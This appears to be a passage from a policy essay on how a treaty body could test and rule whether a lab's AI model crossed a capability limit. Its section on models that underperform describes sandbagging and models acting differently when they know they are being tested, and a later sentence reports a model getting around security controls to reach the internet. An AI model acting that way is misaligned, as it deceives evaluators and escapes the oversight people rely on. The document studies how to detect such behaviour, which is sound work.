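The laboratory and the host state receive the tasks, the model's answers, the scores of all six models and the testers' log. They have eight days to reply. The body does not need to summarise or black out anything, because the case against the laboratory contains no secret information from the provider.

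The laboratory replies that 20 of the 400 tasks closely resemble problems in its training data, so the model may have remembered the answers. The laboratory is right, and the model had solved 17 of those 20. Without them the score is 215 out of 380, or 57%, with an interval of about 52% to 62%. The lower end is still above 50%, so the result stands. If the laboratory had found 40 such tasks, and the model had solved 34 of them, the lower end would have fallen to 49.9%, and the testers would have had to replace the tasks before anyone could rule. Only the laboratory knew its training data well enough to raise this objection.

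The host state objects that a foreign intelligence service must have prompted the inspection, and that the laboratory also does military work. The body doesn't have to confirm or deny the first claim, because the treaty allows inspections without a stated reason. To address the second, the body offers to let the host state's officials watch the inspectors and check that they took nothing unrelated to the trigger.

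At this stage the separation fails if the panel rejects an explanation for a reason that the laboratory cannot find in the file. For example, the laboratory might say it had never measured a score above 50%. If the panel called this unbelievable, the laboratory could fairly ask why, because the test result proves what the model can do but gives little reason to think that anyone lied about it.

### The ruling and the review

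Five panel members who have read only the open file find that the model meets the trigger. In their ruling, they identify the model by its fingerprint and give the number of tasks, the score, the interval and the answer to each objection. They order the laboratory to stop all further training of the model, including reinforcement learning, because that stage can add much capability without changing the loss. They also report how the other five models scored.

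In every ruling, the body includes the same sentence stating that it may have received confidential information about the laboratory and that the panel has not read any. Readers therefore cannot tell from the sentence whether there was a tip, but they can check whether the conclusion follows from the published numbers. If it doesn't, something outside the file has probably influenced the panel.

The laboratory asks for a review, and the halt continues in the meantime. The second panel can order a new test of the same file with 400 unused tasks, whereas most appeal courts can only reread the evidence. Suppose the model succeeds on 216 of the 400 tasks, or 54%. On its own, that gives an interval of about 49% to 59%, which does not prove that the trigger was met. Pooled with the first test, the score is 431 out of 780, and the interval is about 52% to 59%, which does prove it. The treaty must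 specify beforehand how to combine the results, because a panel that could choose between these methods after seeing the scores could reach whichever result it preferred.

The independent reader also confirms to the second panel, without describing the transcript, that it contains nothing helpful to the laboratory that the tests failed to address. She compares the list of people who opened the secret file with the names of the testers and the first panel. If a name appears on both lists, the second panel should treat the first ruling as tainted and decide the case again from the new test.

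### Deleted and withheld models

The case was easy because the laboratory still had the model and handed it over. If it had deleted the model, nobody could have measured the score again. Retraining the model would be expensive and would create what the treaty forbids. The laboratory's own test logs would be the best substitute, if they survived.

Computing records can show that a model is missing. Inspectors add up the chip-hours a data centre had available and subtract the work that the laboratory can account for. They can check the laboratory's account by repeating small parts of the declared work on machines that both sides trust. By the estimates behind the draft superintelligence treaty, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 H100 chip-hours. A site with 5,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 60 days. If the laboratory can account for 95% of them, the remaining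 360,000 are enough for a run of that size.

This makes the method demanding, since an honest laboratory with slightly careless records could look like one that was hiding a model. Even a proven gap shows only that the chips were used for something. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, well below outside estimates. If outsiders can be that wrong about the training compute of a model they can use, a trigger body should not try to infer a missing model's score from its computing records.

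The body would do better to rule on the missing file itself. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a failure to cooperate as a procedural violation. The laboratory can dispute that charge with open evidence, such as by showing that it deletes old versions on a fixed schedule.

### Models that underperform in tests

A high score on fresh, sealed tasks is good evidence that a model can do them, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it cannot. The laboratory may have trained the model to look weak, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this awareness of being tested as one reason why testing only the finished model is not enough. A November report from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and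 colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

Suppose the newest model had scored 35%, and the engineer on the call had said, "We've taught it to fail." The tip would then be the most obvious explanation for the low score, and the panel would find it hardest to ignore. But inspectors can look for the same explanation openly:

- They can compare the score with the laboratory's own logs. If the model scored 61% there in October, the laboratory has to explain the fall.
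- They can test earlier versions. A model that gets worse at AI research while improving at everything else is suspicious.
- They can train copies of all six models briefly on a few similar tasks. If the suspect model jumps from 35% to 60% and the others gain three points each, it probably had the ability already.

The last method needs the comparison models because brief training also teaches new skills. If all six models improved by 25 points, the gain would not be evidence of deliberate weakness. If none of these checks found evidence, the body would have to close the case or keep watching the laboratory, even if it had a recording of a confession, because its ruling can rest only on open material.

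### Tests that are too dangerous to show

If the trigger concerned biological weapons, the body could not publish its tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices try to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. Both the task list and a record of which answers worked would be useful to a terrorist.

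These tests are also slow and imprecise, because they use people. Suppose 12 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 5 of 40 succeed without it. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 35. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 9 to 26. Finding and supervising 320 novices could take months, so the temptation to decide on the basis of a tip would last much longer than with a test that runs on computers.

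One way to let the laboratory challenge such a test is to use cleared experts from both sides. The laboratory names a biologist, the host state names another, and the body names two. All four see the tasks, the answers and the scoring, and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree on. This is better than using a special advocate, because a biologist can spot a badly designed experiment that a lawyer would usually miss. The laboratory's expert should be free to ask the laboratory about the model's settings, as long as she doesn't describe the tasks.

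Experts whom everyone trusts are hard to find. Few biologists know both AI testing and weapons, and many of those work for governments or AI companies. Each extra reader could leak the material, and a rival state's expert might pass what she learned to her government. If the host state refuses to clear the laboratory's first choice, it should have to accept another from a list agreed in advance, so that it cannot leave the laboratory without an expert.

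Sealing the test in advance guards against a different risk, that someone shaped it to fit the tip. Before any tip arrives, the body writes the tasks, scoring rules and pass mark, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Anyone can later have a cleared expert confirm that the file still matches it. The method reveals nothing dangerous and costs very little, but it can't show that the test was well designed.

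A trigger body needs both methods, since the seal proves when the body wrote the test and the experts can judge its content. The body should also write many more tasks than it needs, draw some at random for each case and then retire them. Otherwise, a laboratory whose model has taken the test could train its next model on the questions.

Testers can sometimes make cyber tests safer by building a computer network with invented flaws, so that the answers are useless against any real system. Biology tests have fewer such substitutes, because the steps that make a substitute experiment realistic often also make it dangerous.

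### What inspectors could establish today

Much of the invented case needs no new technology. With a laboratory's cooperation, inspectors could already count chips, copy logs, interview staff and test a model on guarded machines. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence the methods closest to ready. Monitoring built into chips, or attached to them, could eventually show what a data centre has been computing, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade it until researchers solve many remaining problems. So inspectors today could often prove that a laboratory's declared model is over a limit, but they could not prove that a country has no undeclared model over it.

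Outsiders have recently gained more access to the leading American companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that their access falls short of what its chief executive had promised. These arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are not yet standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, or a settled way to fund them. A trigger body would have to pay its testers itself, because a ruling by people on the laboratory's payroll would not be credible.

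Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific claims by the developer and then report publicly. A trigger fits this design well because a test can refute a claim such as "This model completes fewer than half of these tasks."

Other measures would be harder to turn into a ruling. According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes replacing a single limit on loss with a combination of a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. An index has the same sampling problem as the 100-task test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty had set the limit at 153, nobody could have proved from this score that the model crossed it.

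Research speed is the least suitable of the three triggers for a binding finding. METR found that much of the redacted evidence about acceleration at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. A body that used research speed as its trigger would be ruling on ambiguous, confidential evidence even when it had received no tip. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Inspectors could use that figure to help decide which laboratory to visit next.

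### Whether 24 days is too long

Frontier laboratories care about delays of a few weeks. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, who called this "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Developers can evidently survive such delays, but a company is worse off when a delay is imposed on it while its rivals carry on than when it chooses to delay.

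In the invented case, the laboratory can keep training for all 24 days and loses only the use of its newest model for research during the first 14. The test results are in by the time that restriction expires, so the panel can extend it on evidence the laboratory has already seen.

The delay also matters to everyone who might be harmed. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a 24-day delay is about a ninth of it. By the estimates cited earlier, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by roughly 7% to 24% in those 24 days. The field therefore advances fairly little during the inquiry. The greater danger is what this laboratory does with this model. The restriction on research use covers part of that danger, but it would not stop the model from escaping or being stolen. If inspectors found weak security on the second day, they would have good open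 grounds for a temporary pause.

A test result over the limit still supports the case weeks later. Further training rarely makes a model much weaker, so a model that was over the limit on day 4 is almost certainly still over it on day 24. A result below the limit goes out of date much faster, so the body should repeat the test if training continues.

The procedure could be faster. With sealed tests ready and inspectors already based at the large laboratories, the body might have a score within five days of the tip. It should keep the eight days for the reply, because that is when the laboratory found the 20 faulty tasks, though these days will be the most tempting to cut once the body has a clear result. If the danger is too great to wait that long, the body should pause the training on the basis of the test and hear the reply during the pause.
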